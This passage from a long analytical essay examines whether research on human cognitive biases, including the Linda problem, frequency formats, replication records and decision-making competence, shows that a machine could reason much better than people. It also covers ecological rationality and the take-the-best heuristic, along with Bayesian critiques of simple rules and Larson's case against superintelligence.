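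Human tests lean the other way, because their designers include only tasks that people can do. Yampolskiy collects tasks at which people are poor or hopeless. For example, people find fairly short routes through a set of cities, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest city next. Including tasks like that would raise the average headroom considerably, though few people need the longest route. Premise 4 concerns the average over tasks that matter, such as science, engineering and planning, and the early writers gave no weights for them.

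### How strongly biases favour a large design gap

Consider two hypotheses. On one, the design gap is large, and people could reason much better with the data and computing power they have. On the other, the human mind is well designed, and people err mainly because data and computing power are scarce. The strength of the evidence from biases is a likelihood ratio, as in the cab problem:

likelihood ratio = P(biases, if the design gap is large) / P(biases, if the design gap is small)

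A badly designed mind would almost certainly show biases, so the top number is close to 1 and the ratio depends mainly on the bottom number. With invented figures of 0.95 and 0.10, the ratio is 9.5, and someone who began undecided should become about 90% confident that the design gap is large. If the bottom number is 0.80, the ratio is only about 1.2, and confidence rises from 50% to 54%.

There are good reasons to think the bottom number is high. Even a well-designed mind has to take shortcuts on large problems, and a fixed shortcut tends to err in the same direction each time. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* gives an example. A mind that approximates Bayes' rule by recalling a few especially good examples would seem to judge by representativeness, the heuristic that Tversky and Kahneman proposed for the Linda problem.

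None of this proves that human shortcuts are good. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that, under three theories of how minds cope with limited computing power, finding a suitable design is itself intractable for evolution. This is a reason to assign higher odds to a large design gap before looking at any biases.

The mere existence of biases is therefore weak evidence. Errors that a well-designed mind would be unlikely to make are much stronger evidence, and some observations would help identify such errors.

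One meaning of headroom is that an error can be removed without extra effort. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, had people guide a spider through a web to collect hidden rewards. Looking at a reward in advance cost $1, to represent the effort of thinking. The largest gains and losses lay at the ends of the routes, so the best strategy was to inspect the ends first and stop on finding the highest possible reward. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best strategy scores 100, people who practised without feedback averaged 77.0. Those who practised with a computer tutor that corrected how they planned averaged 94.4, "without having to think harder". The training also helped on a longer planning task, where people averaged 57.5 without feedback and 74.6 with the tutor.

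This is direct evidence of a design gap on one task. But the experimenters had built the game to reward looking far ahead, and a computer had calculated the best strategy beforehand. People may also close such a gap with practice. In *Strategic Adaptation to Task Characteristics, Incentives, and Individual Differences in Dual-Tasking*, people doing two tasks at once did not consistently use the strategies that a model predicted would suit them best, and the researchers thought that some had needed more trials to learn those strategies.

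It would also help to know whether more able people avoid the error. If they do, they could have either better methods or more computing power, as with the link between intelligence and overconfidence. Only better methods would mean that the average person has a design gap. The graduate students who did better on the Linda problem had taken statistics courses, which suggests better methods, but psychologists have much broader evidence on individual differences.

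Finally, an error might harm people outside the laboratory. A mind that spends limited effort well should make most of its mistakes where they do little harm, so errors that regularly lose people money, health or time are evidence of a design gap. This evidence is not conclusive, because avoiding a harmful error may take more time or effort than it is worth. Forgetting to compare prices on a large purchase is hard to excuse on those grounds. But a chess player who loses because she could not search another million positions has not misused her brain.

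## Are the catalogued errors really errors?

The Linda problem supports premise 1 only if the students answered the question the experimenters meant to ask and the experimenters graded the answers by the right rule. Critics have disputed both since the early 1980s. Premise 2 also requires evidence that the errors harm people outside the laboratory.

### What "probable" means to a student

In the simplest misreading, which Loosemore raised in 2006, the plain "bank teller" means a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had considered this in 1983. They asked 119 students to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which makes sense even when one statement includes the other, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. For another 75 students, they changed the plain statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the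 feminist movement. The error rate fell to 57%, so the misreading may explain some of the original answers, but more than half the students still made the error when the wording ruled out the misreading.

Another 58 students read two arguments about Linda. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist. Of these students, 65% found the second argument more convincing, which is hard to explain by ambiguous wording.

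Experimenters can also remove the contrast by showing each statement to a different group. In one such experiment, one group of analysts judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in diplomatic relations, while another judged only the chance of a break in relations. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) that the second group had no reason to read the statement as a break without an invasion.

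The word "probable" is more ambiguous. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect everything a speaker tells them to be relevant. The conjunction rule gives the answer without the description of Linda, so a student who assumes the description is there for a reason may conclude that "probable" means something like "plausible", and a feminist bank teller does make a more plausible story.

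To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word, as used in the problem, to an imaginary person who spoke little German. Fifteen of the 18 had broken the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical meaning. The most common paraphrase was "possibility".

In a second experiment, with 90 students in Salzburg, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group. This gave them a use for her description, so they were freer to interpret the next question mathematically. The error rate was 59% with the typicality question and 88% without it. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, the rates were 27% and 82%.

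That is a large effect, though each group had only 22 to 24 people. The recordings also show that some students ranked the options correctly without using the conjunction rule. Sixteen of the students who thought aloud after the typicality question ranked the feminist bank teller last. Five of them mentioned that one group contains the other, but seven thought that nobody could be both a bank teller and a feminist.

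The meaning of "probable" cannot be the whole explanation, because the betting version of the problem does not use the word and most students still chose the worse bet, although their prize was imaginary. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, tested the original question with real money on 361 students in California. Some received $4 for the right answer and others a flat $2 for any answer. Some could also discuss the question in pairs or threes before answering individually.

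| Share making the error | Flat payment | $4 for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. The students offered $4 also heard that there was a correct answer, which may have led them to treat the question as a logic puzzle, so the effect of the money alone is unclear. Either way, people who could not apply the rule would not have improved much. Most of these students needed only a little more thought or a short conversation to get the question right, though a third of those working alone for the reward still got it wrong.

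### Counts instead of probabilities

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. Some statisticians hold that probability describes only how often something happens in a long series of cases. On that view, the laws of probability do not apply to an opinion about one woman, such as Linda. Gigerenzer proposed asking about frequencies instead. In one version, 200 women fit Linda's description, and the student estimates how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

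Asking about frequencies instead of probabilities often reduces conjunction errors greatly. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 Munich students about frequencies, none broke the conjunction rule. In a 1988 study by the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, the average error rate over seven problems fell from 73% to 23%. Tversky and Kahneman had discovered the effect themselves in 1983, with a question about men's ages and heart attacks. Hertwig and Gigerenzer give the error rates in that study as 58% with probabilities and 25% with counts, though Kahneman and Tversky later gave the first figure as 65%. Part of the improvement comes from asking for numbers, since the usual Linda problem asks for a ranking. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about 30 points of a typical 70-point drop to that change.

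Counts also help people use base rates. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that students solved 16% of problems like the medical test when they read probabilities and 46% when they read counts. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs reviewed 35 articles in 2017 and found lower averages of 4% and 24%. Counts make the arithmetic easier, since the medical problem then takes only one division.

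People do better when a problem gives counts instead of percentages. Gigerenzer takes this as a sign that human minds suit the form in which people met information before anyone published percentages. That may excuse the errors, but it still leaves room for a mind that reasons better. The two formats contain the same information, and turning a percentage into a count takes very little work. If that step raises the success rate, the minds of people who fail to take it have a design weakness on problems stated in percentages.

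Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They argued that counts help mainly because a person who sees both questions can notice that one category contains the other. When one group of people estimated the number of bank tellers and another estimated the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", the second group's average estimate was higher, even though both groups were asked for counts. Gigerenzer's *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) replied that he had never claimed that counts make every illusion disappear, and that his models predict when counts help. He also objected that heuristics such as representativeness are so vague that they can explain any result.

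Ralph Hertwig then found a possible flaw in the 1996 experiment. Participants might have taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the active feminists, just as "We invited friends and colleagues" refers to everyone in either group. He asked students in Munich to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were bank tellers "who are" active in the feminist movement.

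Hertwig and Kahneman tried to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one of the target groups. The main test used the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which cannot include people who belong to only one of the two groups. Hertwig predicted that the error would vanish with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

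| Average estimate out of 100 | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with one unrelated group to estimate | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Experiment 2, with no unrelated groups | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| Experiment 3, with five unrelated groups | 14 | 26 | 23 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, with no unrelated groups | 10 | 19 | 20 |

Kahneman was right in the first and third experiments and Hertwig in the second. Kahneman said the second result completely surprised him, and he accepted that the experiments had found conditions in which people override representativeness. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one of the causes.

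In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (the last row of the table), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people and left out the unrelated groups, as in the one experiment that had favoured Hertwig. The error appeared equally with both wordings, but not for James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. People guessed that 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15 or 16 were both Republicans and artists. James's description fits an artist as well as Linda's fits a feminist, so representativeness alone does not predict when people will make the error.

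Hertwig warned against comparing the averages of separate groups. In an experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, one group rated how large the number 9 is and another group rated 221. The average rating was higher for 9, presumably because each group compared its number with different ones. The warning applies less to the Linda problem, since everyone estimated a number of women out of 100, but the averages still cannot show that any one person held inconsistent beliefs.

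Other catalogued findings have a mixed replication record. Anchoring is among the most reliable. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page from a network that tracks replications, lists a 2024 study that found the effect robust but cast doubt on what makes it stronger or weaker. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 effects in 36 samples, and anchoring, framing and reluctance to abandon sunk costs all reappeared. Feldman (2019), in *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making*, counted 23 successes and seven likely failures among 39 completed replications. In a famous demonstration of availability, people misjudged how often letters appear in different positions in words. According to Gigerenzer, the only attempt to repeat it found no systematic bias. Priming, the claim that incidental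 cues steer behaviour, has the worst record. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals* describes a study in which thinking about professors improved quiz scores by 13 percentage points, but when the study was repeated with 4,493 people, the gain was 0.02 points. For comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that about 49% of papers across those fields replicated, and that the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

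### Whether the standard fits the case

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a more radical objection in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). He argued that philosophers justify a rule of good reasoning by checking it against what ordinary people accept on reflection. A theory of people's underlying ability to reason has to fit the same intuitions, so that ability cannot conflict with the rules. On this view, experiments can reveal slips, ignorance of mathematics or susceptibility to trick questions, but never a fault in the ability itself. Schubert rejects the view, which he summarises as saying that the majority's way of reasoning is right by definition.

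One commenter on Schubert's post compared reasoning to adding a long column of numbers. Most people make mistakes in long sums, but each sum still has one correct total. Cohen could call those mistakes slips, but that matters little for the argument about machines, because a machine that avoided them would still get more answers right.

Cohen also defended the answer most people give to problems like the cab problem. In his example, a patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time for each disease indicates B. Cohen thought the patient should take the treatment for B, because he cares about his own case and not about success over a long run of patients. Among 100 such patients, 95 would have A and five would have B. The test would indicate B for four of the five and, wrongly, for 19 of the 95. If all 23 took the treatment for B,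 19 would receive the wrong treatment, and no patient could tell whether he was one of the other four. If the standard is success in the world, the base rate should count here, unless the patient knows something that sets him apart from the rest.

The critics have a better case on the false consensus effect. Researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent!". Those who agreed guessed that 63.5% of their fellow students would also agree, while those who refused guessed that 23.3% would agree. Psychologists treated this difference as a bias. Schubert recounts a reply by Robyn Dawes and Matthew Mulford that compares each student to someone drawing one ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If every mix was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a two-thirds chance that the next ball will have the same colour. By that reasoning, the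 two groups should have answered about 67% and 33%. The first group was very close and the second was ten points too low, so most of the difference between them was sound inference from a sample of one.

Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, questions the standard used to judge choices. The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out the axioms behind expected utility in 1954, called it utterly ridiculous to plan a whole life by them, and said they could not be applied even to planning a picnic or playing chess. A person planning a picnic cannot list everything that might happen. Checking one's own preferences for consistency also becomes impossible as the options multiply. One axiom requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Ten websites make 45 pairs, but the billion or so that existed in 2016 make about 10¹⁸.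 No person or machine can meet such a standard in full, which is one of Gigerenzer's reasons for confining it to small worlds, where every option and outcome is known.

This does limit what "the best possible" can mean, since no machine will be perfectly consistent across all its beliefs. But it does little to excuse the answers about Linda, because checking the conjunction rule takes one comparison and doesn't require listing everything Linda might be doing.

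### What more able people do

Stanovich argues that the conventional answers are correct, because able people tend to give them. He bases this argument on research he did with Richard West. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), they report that people of high measured ability gave the conventional answer more often on many problems. Of 150 students who ranked the statements about Linda, the 29 who avoided the fallacy scored an average of 82 points higher than the others on the SAT, the American university entrance test.

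Stanovich and West also report how strongly SAT scores correlate with performance on reasoning tasks, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was about 0.47 for judging whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion is easy or hard to believe, about 0.39 for choosing which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule, and 0.35 for preferring good statistics to a vivid anecdote. Able students may just be better at guessing what a test-setter wants, so the pattern does not prove that the standards are right. It does make it less likely that the students who gave the approved answers had misunderstood the questions. On base-rate questions like the cab problem, the more able students showed no consistent tendency to give the standard answer, so this method does not support the standard answer to the cab problem, which Cohen disputed.

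Many other biases have little to do with cognitive ability. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West found almost no relation between ability and anchoring, framing or sunk-cost effects. The same was true of the conjunction error when each student saw only one of the statements about Linda. More able people seem to do better only when something prompts them to look for a conflict between intuition and rule, as the usual Linda question does by showing both statements together.

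Favouring one's own side is a clear example. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak describe an experiment on this in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013). American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and about 78% wanted the United States to ban it. Other students read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had the same record, and only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high SAT scores favoured their own country's car just as much as students with lower scores did.

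These two patterns have different implications for how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Where abler people show less bias, the experiments mostly measure the gap between ordinary people and the best, and a correlation cannot show whether better methods or more mental capacity produce that gap. Where ability makes no difference, more of the capacity the SAT measures does not remove the bias. Sotala's suggestion that limited computing power causes overconfidence and hindsight bias would not explain these cases. Such a bias could come from something that even the ablest human minds lack, and a faster machine that reasoned as people do would still have it. Or the bias may serve a purpose, such as winning allies, that is left out of the standard used to call it an error.

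### What the errors cost

If premise 2 is right, people who break the rules should do worse at what they are trying to do. Gigerenzer describes searching the research literature with Hal Arkes and Hertwig for evidence that inconsistency makes people poorer, sicker, less happy or more often wrong. More than 100 studies dealt with circular preferences, and none showed anyone becoming a money pump. Over 1,000 articles concerned preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on another. Only four tested whether the reversals left people worse off, and the reversals largely disappeared once people received financial feedback or others began to trade against them.

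In a study of 133 economists deciding whether to be screened for prostate cancer, those whose beliefs were consistent under Bayes' rule held no more true beliefs about screening than the rest, and the most consistent economist held the largest number of false beliefs.

Gigerenzer warns that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. He found four relevant articles out of 1,000, which mainly shows that psychologists seldom looked. His search also concerned broken rules of consistency, and a perfectly consistent person can still be badly misinformed. It is more informative that the errors disappeared after feedback. This suggests that people correct inconsistencies when the losses are quick and obvious, but it doesn't show whether they do so in decisions such as choosing a pension, where feedback takes decades.

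In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff looked directly for harm from such errors in people's lives. Their test measured resistance to framing and sunk costs, overconfidence, and whether people's estimates of different risks were consistent. They also asked people which of a long list of bad outcomes they had experienced, from missing a flight to going bankrupt. People who scored better on the test reported fewer bad outcomes, with a correlation of about 0.3. Some relationship remained after they controlled for cognitive ability, social background and decision-making style.

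The people in the study reported their own histories, and having less money or more stress could cause bad outcomes and also lower someone's score. Even if the relationship were entirely causal, differences in competence would account for only about 9% of the variation in outcomes. That would be enough for premise 2 but not for premise 4. The correlation may also understate the harm, because the harm from an error that everyone makes would not show up in a comparison between people.

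## When simple rules are as accurate as complex ones

The argument from biases is somewhat weaker if errors do people little harm. Ecological rationality also challenges it more directly, because people's simple rules may already be about as accurate as any method could be with the same data. Where that is true, the design gap and the computing gap are both close to zero, and a machine that knew only what a person knows would gain almost nothing from better methods or faster hardware. Much of the evidence comes from computer simulations of one rule, take-the-best.

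### Deciding on one clue

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, described take-the-best as a way to answer questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It has four steps:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, check the most reliable clue for each city.
3. If you know that one city has the feature and don't know the same of the other, choose the first city and stop.
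4. Otherwise, move on to the next most reliable clue. If you run out of clues, guess.

A clue's validity measures its reliability. It is the share of correct answers among the pairs where the clue favours one city. When only one city in a pair had a football team in Germany's top league, that city was larger 87% of the time. Being the national capital had a validity of 100%, but it helped with only 2% of pairs.

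The first four clues don't help decide whether Hamburg or Cologne was larger. Neither was the national capital, and both had hosted an exposition, had a top-league team and were on the Intercity train line. The fifth clue, being a state capital, applied only to Hamburg, so a person using take-the-best would stop there and choose Hamburg. That is correct, since Hamburg had 1.65 million inhabitants and Cologne had 0.95 million. The sixth clue would have favoured Cologne, because large German cities tend to have one-letter codes on their licence plates, and Cologne has K while Hamburg has HH. Someone who counted all nine clues equally would find five for each city and have to guess.

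The rule also makes mistakes. It picks Dortmund over Essen, which was slightly larger, because only Dortmund had a top-league team.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew anywhere from none to all of the nine facts about each city they recognised. The simulation covered 504 levels of knowledge, with 500 people at each, and each person answered a question about all 3,403 possible pairs of cities.

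The rival methods used every clue. Tallying counts the clues in favour of each city, and weighted tallying gives more weight to the more valid clues. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, sets the weights so that the weighted total fits the known answers as closely as possible. It also allows for overlap between clues. For example, big football clubs and universities tend to be in the same places.

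Take-the-best and weighted tallying both averaged 65.8% correct, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Two other methods scored about 62%, but only because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of. Take-the-best needed an average of 5.9 of the 20 available pieces of information per question. Even a version that checked the clues in random order scored 64.7%.

The amount a person knew mattered much more than the method. Take-the-best scored 62.1% for simulated people who knew a tenth of the facts about the cities they recognised, and 69.1% for those who knew all of them. At each of these levels, the four best methods scored within one point of each other. Looking up the answers in an almanac would have given a score of 100%. More information could therefore have improved scores a great deal on this task, and the simulation gives no reason to doubt that a machine could do better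 simply by having read more.

Knowing more did not always help, since simulated people who recognised every city did worse than those who recognised only some. The reason is clearest for people who know nothing about the cities except their names. When they recognise only one city of a pair, that city is the larger one 80% of the time, according to a survey of 26 Chicago students. Someone who recognises half the cities can use this clue on about half the pairs and has to guess on the rest, averaging 65%. Someone who recognises all of them has to guess every time and averages 50%.

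Psychologists call it a less-is-more effect when extra information or computation makes answers worse. The effect also appeared in real people, as American and German students each did slightly better on questions about the other country's cities than on questions about their own. But a machine could learn every name without losing the clue that recognition provides, as long as it recorded how often each name came up.

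### Old data and new data

The 1996 contest did not test prediction, because regression's weights came from the populations of the same cities it then compared. In a later test, researchers fitted each method to part of a data set and tried it on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages over 20 data sets, on subjects such as house prices, school dropout rates and how long mammals sleep.

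| Method | Clues used | Correct on old data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One clue, chosen in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression scored highest on the data used to fit it, but its score fell by nine points on new data. Take-the-best lost only four points and scored higher on the new data. In *Homo Heuristicus*, the 2009 paper that Sotala cited, Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking experienced decision theorists to predict the result. The theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

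### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians explain results like these by splitting a method's average squared error on new cases into three parts:

error = (statistical bias)² + variance + noise

Statistical bias is how far a method's average prediction, taken over many samples of data, is from the truth. It is different from cognitive bias. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the error that no method can remove.

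Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the temperature at noon next 1 May in a town where the true average for that day and time is 15 degrees. The temperature varies from year to year with a variance of 16, so it is typically about 4 degrees away from the average. The forecaster doesn't know the true average, but she has the town's records for the last two years and knows that the average for the whole country is 13 degrees. She could predict the average of her two records, predict 13, or choose the midpoint between those two predictions.

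| Prediction | Statistical bias squared | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2 years' records | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Always 13 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Halfway, with 2 years' records | 1 | 2 | 16 | 19 |
| Average of 8 years' records | 0 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Halfway, with 8 years' records | 1 | 0.5 | 16 | 17.5 |

With two years of records, she does better to ignore them than to trust them completely. Always guessing 13 is off by 2 degrees on average, but the average of two records is so unreliable that it is off by more. With eight years of records, ignoring them is no longer better. In both cases, a guess halfway between 13 and the average of the records is more accurate than either one.

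Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using random samples of 30 days. The more flexible the curve, the better it matched the days in the sample. But a fairly simple curve was best at predicting the other days, because the flexible ones also followed accidental ups and downs in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

Regression can overfit in the same way when it estimates a weight for every clue and allows for overlap between clues. Take-the-best needs only the order of the clues. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this explanation with a version of take-the-best that accounts for overlap when ordering the clues. It fit the old data better than the plain rule but predicted new cities less well. They then built two artificial environments with known true patterns. In both, nearly all the difference between the two versions came from variance.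 The plain rule predicted better in one environment and worse in the other, even though it suited the second in the sense of having no statistical bias there.

Sometimes the extra clues can't change the answer. Suppose four clues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to only 7, so they can never outweigh the first. Weighing all four therefore gives the same answer as stopping at the first clue that separates the options. Todd and Gigerenzer report that when clues fall off in importance this steeply, take-the-best equals or beats any method that adds up weighted clues.

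### What a faster machine would gain

Gigerenzer's school uses "risk" for small worlds such as lotteries, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Under uncertainty, a person has to estimate the probabilities from limited experience, or may not even know what could happen. According to *Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022), more uncertainty generally makes simple rules more likely to match or beat complex ones.

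The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for working out how to divide money among investments to balance return against risk, but he divided his own retirement savings equally, as about half of ordinary people do. *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2012) describes a study that compared equal division with Markowitz's method and 13 other optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods used ten years of past data, but none consistently earned better returns than equal division. With 50 investments to choose from, Markowitz's method would need about 500 years of data to do better.

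A faster computer cannot supply 500 years of stock prices. When data are this scarce and the world may change before more arrive, the best score with unlimited computing power (S2) may be barely higher than the best score with a person's computing power (S1). If people already use a suitable rule, their actual score (S0) is close to both. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies" here, even if thinking took no time or effort. In the earlier hospital example, the doctor's design gap and computing gap might both be almost zero.

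This is a serious objection to the argument from biases, because it applies to many of the decisions people care about most. But it has two weaknesses. The first is that simulations measure how well a rule performs, while S0 depends on what people do. Some evidence suggests that people use such rules. In the experiments that Todd and Gigerenzer describe, over 90% of participants made choices that fitted the recognition step, even after learning facts that should have led them to abandon it. It is less clear whether people can learn the right order of clues. In two experiments in *Simple heuristics from the adaptive toolbox*, people's ratings of the clues showed some appropriate learning.

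The second weakness is that a tie between two methods does not show that either is close to the best possible. Gigerenzer and Sturm acknowledge this about equal division, which they call better than the alternatives tested but do not claim is best. A machine might also use other kinds of data, such as company accounts, which would provide some of the missing information without waiting 500 years.

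### Larson's argument against superintelligence

Erik Larson, a critic of AI forecasts, has used ecological rationality to argue that machines will not surpass people at all. In *The AI Enthusiast's Fantasy* (2025, reprinted by the website Mind Matters as *Why Humans Aren't That Biased, and Machines Aren't That Smart*), he says that believers in a coming superintelligence have made their forecast look easy by setting a low standard for human thinking.

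Larson relies on *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), in which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King distinguish puzzles, which more information can solve, from mysteries, which have no such solution. People cope with mysteries through insight, stories and rules of thumb, some of which psychologists call biases. A strong dislike of losses, for example, helps someone crossing a busy road. Larson argues that computers can solve only puzzles and that nobody can turn a mystery into a puzzle. He concludes that machines are at an extreme disadvantage in the real world.

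The first half of the argument has some support. If the rules of probability are the wrong standard for most real decisions, the fact that people break them is poor evidence that they could decide much better. But Larson overstates the case on the Linda problem. He follows Kay and King in saying that the subjects had to judge likelihood rather than probability. In fact, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to mark the more probable statement.

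The second half does not follow from ecological rationality. If a situation is so uncertain that extra thinking is useless, a machine can follow the same simple rule as a person and do equally well. Take-the-best can be written in a few lines of code, and *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses it and tallying as starting programs in an automated search for theories of human choice.

To argue that people are ahead of computers, Larson must also claim that people have an ability computers lack. He names abduction, reasoning from a surprising fact to a plausible explanation, and says that nobody has any idea how to build it. Evidence about simple rules cannot support this claim about what engineers can do. His example of failure was self-driving cars, but driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities when he wrote. Contests to predict real outcomes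 are a better test of whether machines can cope with uncertainty.

### Were the rival methods too weak?

Multiple regression is an old method with no protection against overfitting, so beating it on small samples is a modest achievement. The defenders of take-the-best have also tested it against stronger methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a 2003 study in which Nick Chater and colleagues compared the rule with a small neural network and other machine-learning methods on the German cities. It matched or beat them when they could learn from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when they had more. Brighton then pointed out that the test had included cities the methods had already learned from, which favours methods that overfit. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size. This was also the usual result across the 20 data sets.

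The way the data were prepared may have helped the simple rule. In the original tests, researchers converted measurements such as the size of a house into "high" or "low" by splitting them at the median. A house just above the median was then treated the same as a mansion, so a method that can use exact sizes could not do so.

The most important challenge comes from *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018). In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what a reasoner believes before seeing the data, and a strong prior takes a lot of data to change. In the temperature example, always saying 13 is like having a prior so strong that no record could change it. Averaging the records is like having no prior, and choosing a number halfway between 13 and that average is like having a moderate one.

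Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of two statistical methods, reached when each method's prior becomes infinitely strong. The method for tallying is a form of regression whose prior favours small weights. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink and also become equal relative to one another, so in the limit the method just counts clues. The method for take-the-best has a prior that plays down the overlap between clues. When this prior is infinitely strong, the method ignores overlap completely and, with a suitable rule for making the final choice, always agrees with take-the-best. With no prior, both methods give the same answers as regression or a close variant of it.

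They then tested priors across the whole range of strengths on the same 20 data sets that had made the simple rules famous. For each data set, they repeatedly chose a random set of comparisons to learn from and tested the methods on the rest. A prior of intermediate strength did best on all 20. On house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100.

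The less-is-more effects in these data therefore depend on which method the simple rules are compared with. Ignoring information is better than giving it too much weight, as regression does with small samples, but giving it the right weight is better still. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is "rarely, if ever optimal". Todd and Gigerenzer's own results are consistent with this. They reported that the simple rules did nearly as well as much more sophisticated Bayesian methods, which implies that the Bayesian methods did slightly better.

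So even on the defenders' chosen examples, a reasoner with the same data could beat the simple rule on all 20 data sets, though not necessarily by much. The defenders reply, among other things, that a reasoner must choose the strength of the prior before seeing the answers. They also argue that a Bayesian method is certain to make the best use of the data only if its assumptions about the world are correct, and under real uncertainty nobody can check them all.

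A related reply is that simple rules may hold up better when conditions change. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that the most important clues tend to stay useful while minor ones come and go, so a rule that relies only on the strongest clues may last longer. Parpart and colleagues' test could not show whether this happens, because they drew their training and test cases from the same data. The argument is plausible, but a machine that expected such changes could also give minor clues less weight.

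*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) proves that a reasoner who is unsure how reliable the clues are does best to take them in order of validity and stop after a certain number. Under a further condition on the clues, this procedure makes the same choices as take-the-best. The simple rule then cannot be improved on, but the paper does not show how common these circumstances are.

Finally, the better methods may need more computation than a brain can do. Parpart and colleagues accept this as a possibility, in which case a machine with enough computing power could do better than the simple rules. They also suggest that the brain may already use a method of intermediate strength, and that people only appear to follow simple rules because this method gives similar answers. If so, people have less room for improvement than a comparison with take-the-best suggests.

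### Choosing the right rule

Take-the-best suits problems where some clues are much better than others, and tallying suits problems where the clues are about equally good. A person who has both rules still has to know which one to use. Wallin and Gärdenfors, in *Smart people who make simple heuristics work*, argue that choosing a rule and learning which clues matter are more central to ecological rationality than the rules themselves.

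Choosing the right simple rule for an environment may be very hard. Todd and Gigerenzer mock theories that require reasoners with supernatural powers, which they call demons. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, made the same charge against Todd and Gigerenzer's own theory, ecological rationality, since something has to fit the rules to the environment. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that three theories leave evolution with an intractable problem, including the theory that people have a toolbox of simple rules. The rules are easy to use, but the process that selects them has to do the difficult computation.

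Gigerenzer's school says that people should use simple rules wherever they work well. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) argues that people can do this only if they can also tell where each rule works, even if anyone can follow the rules themselves.

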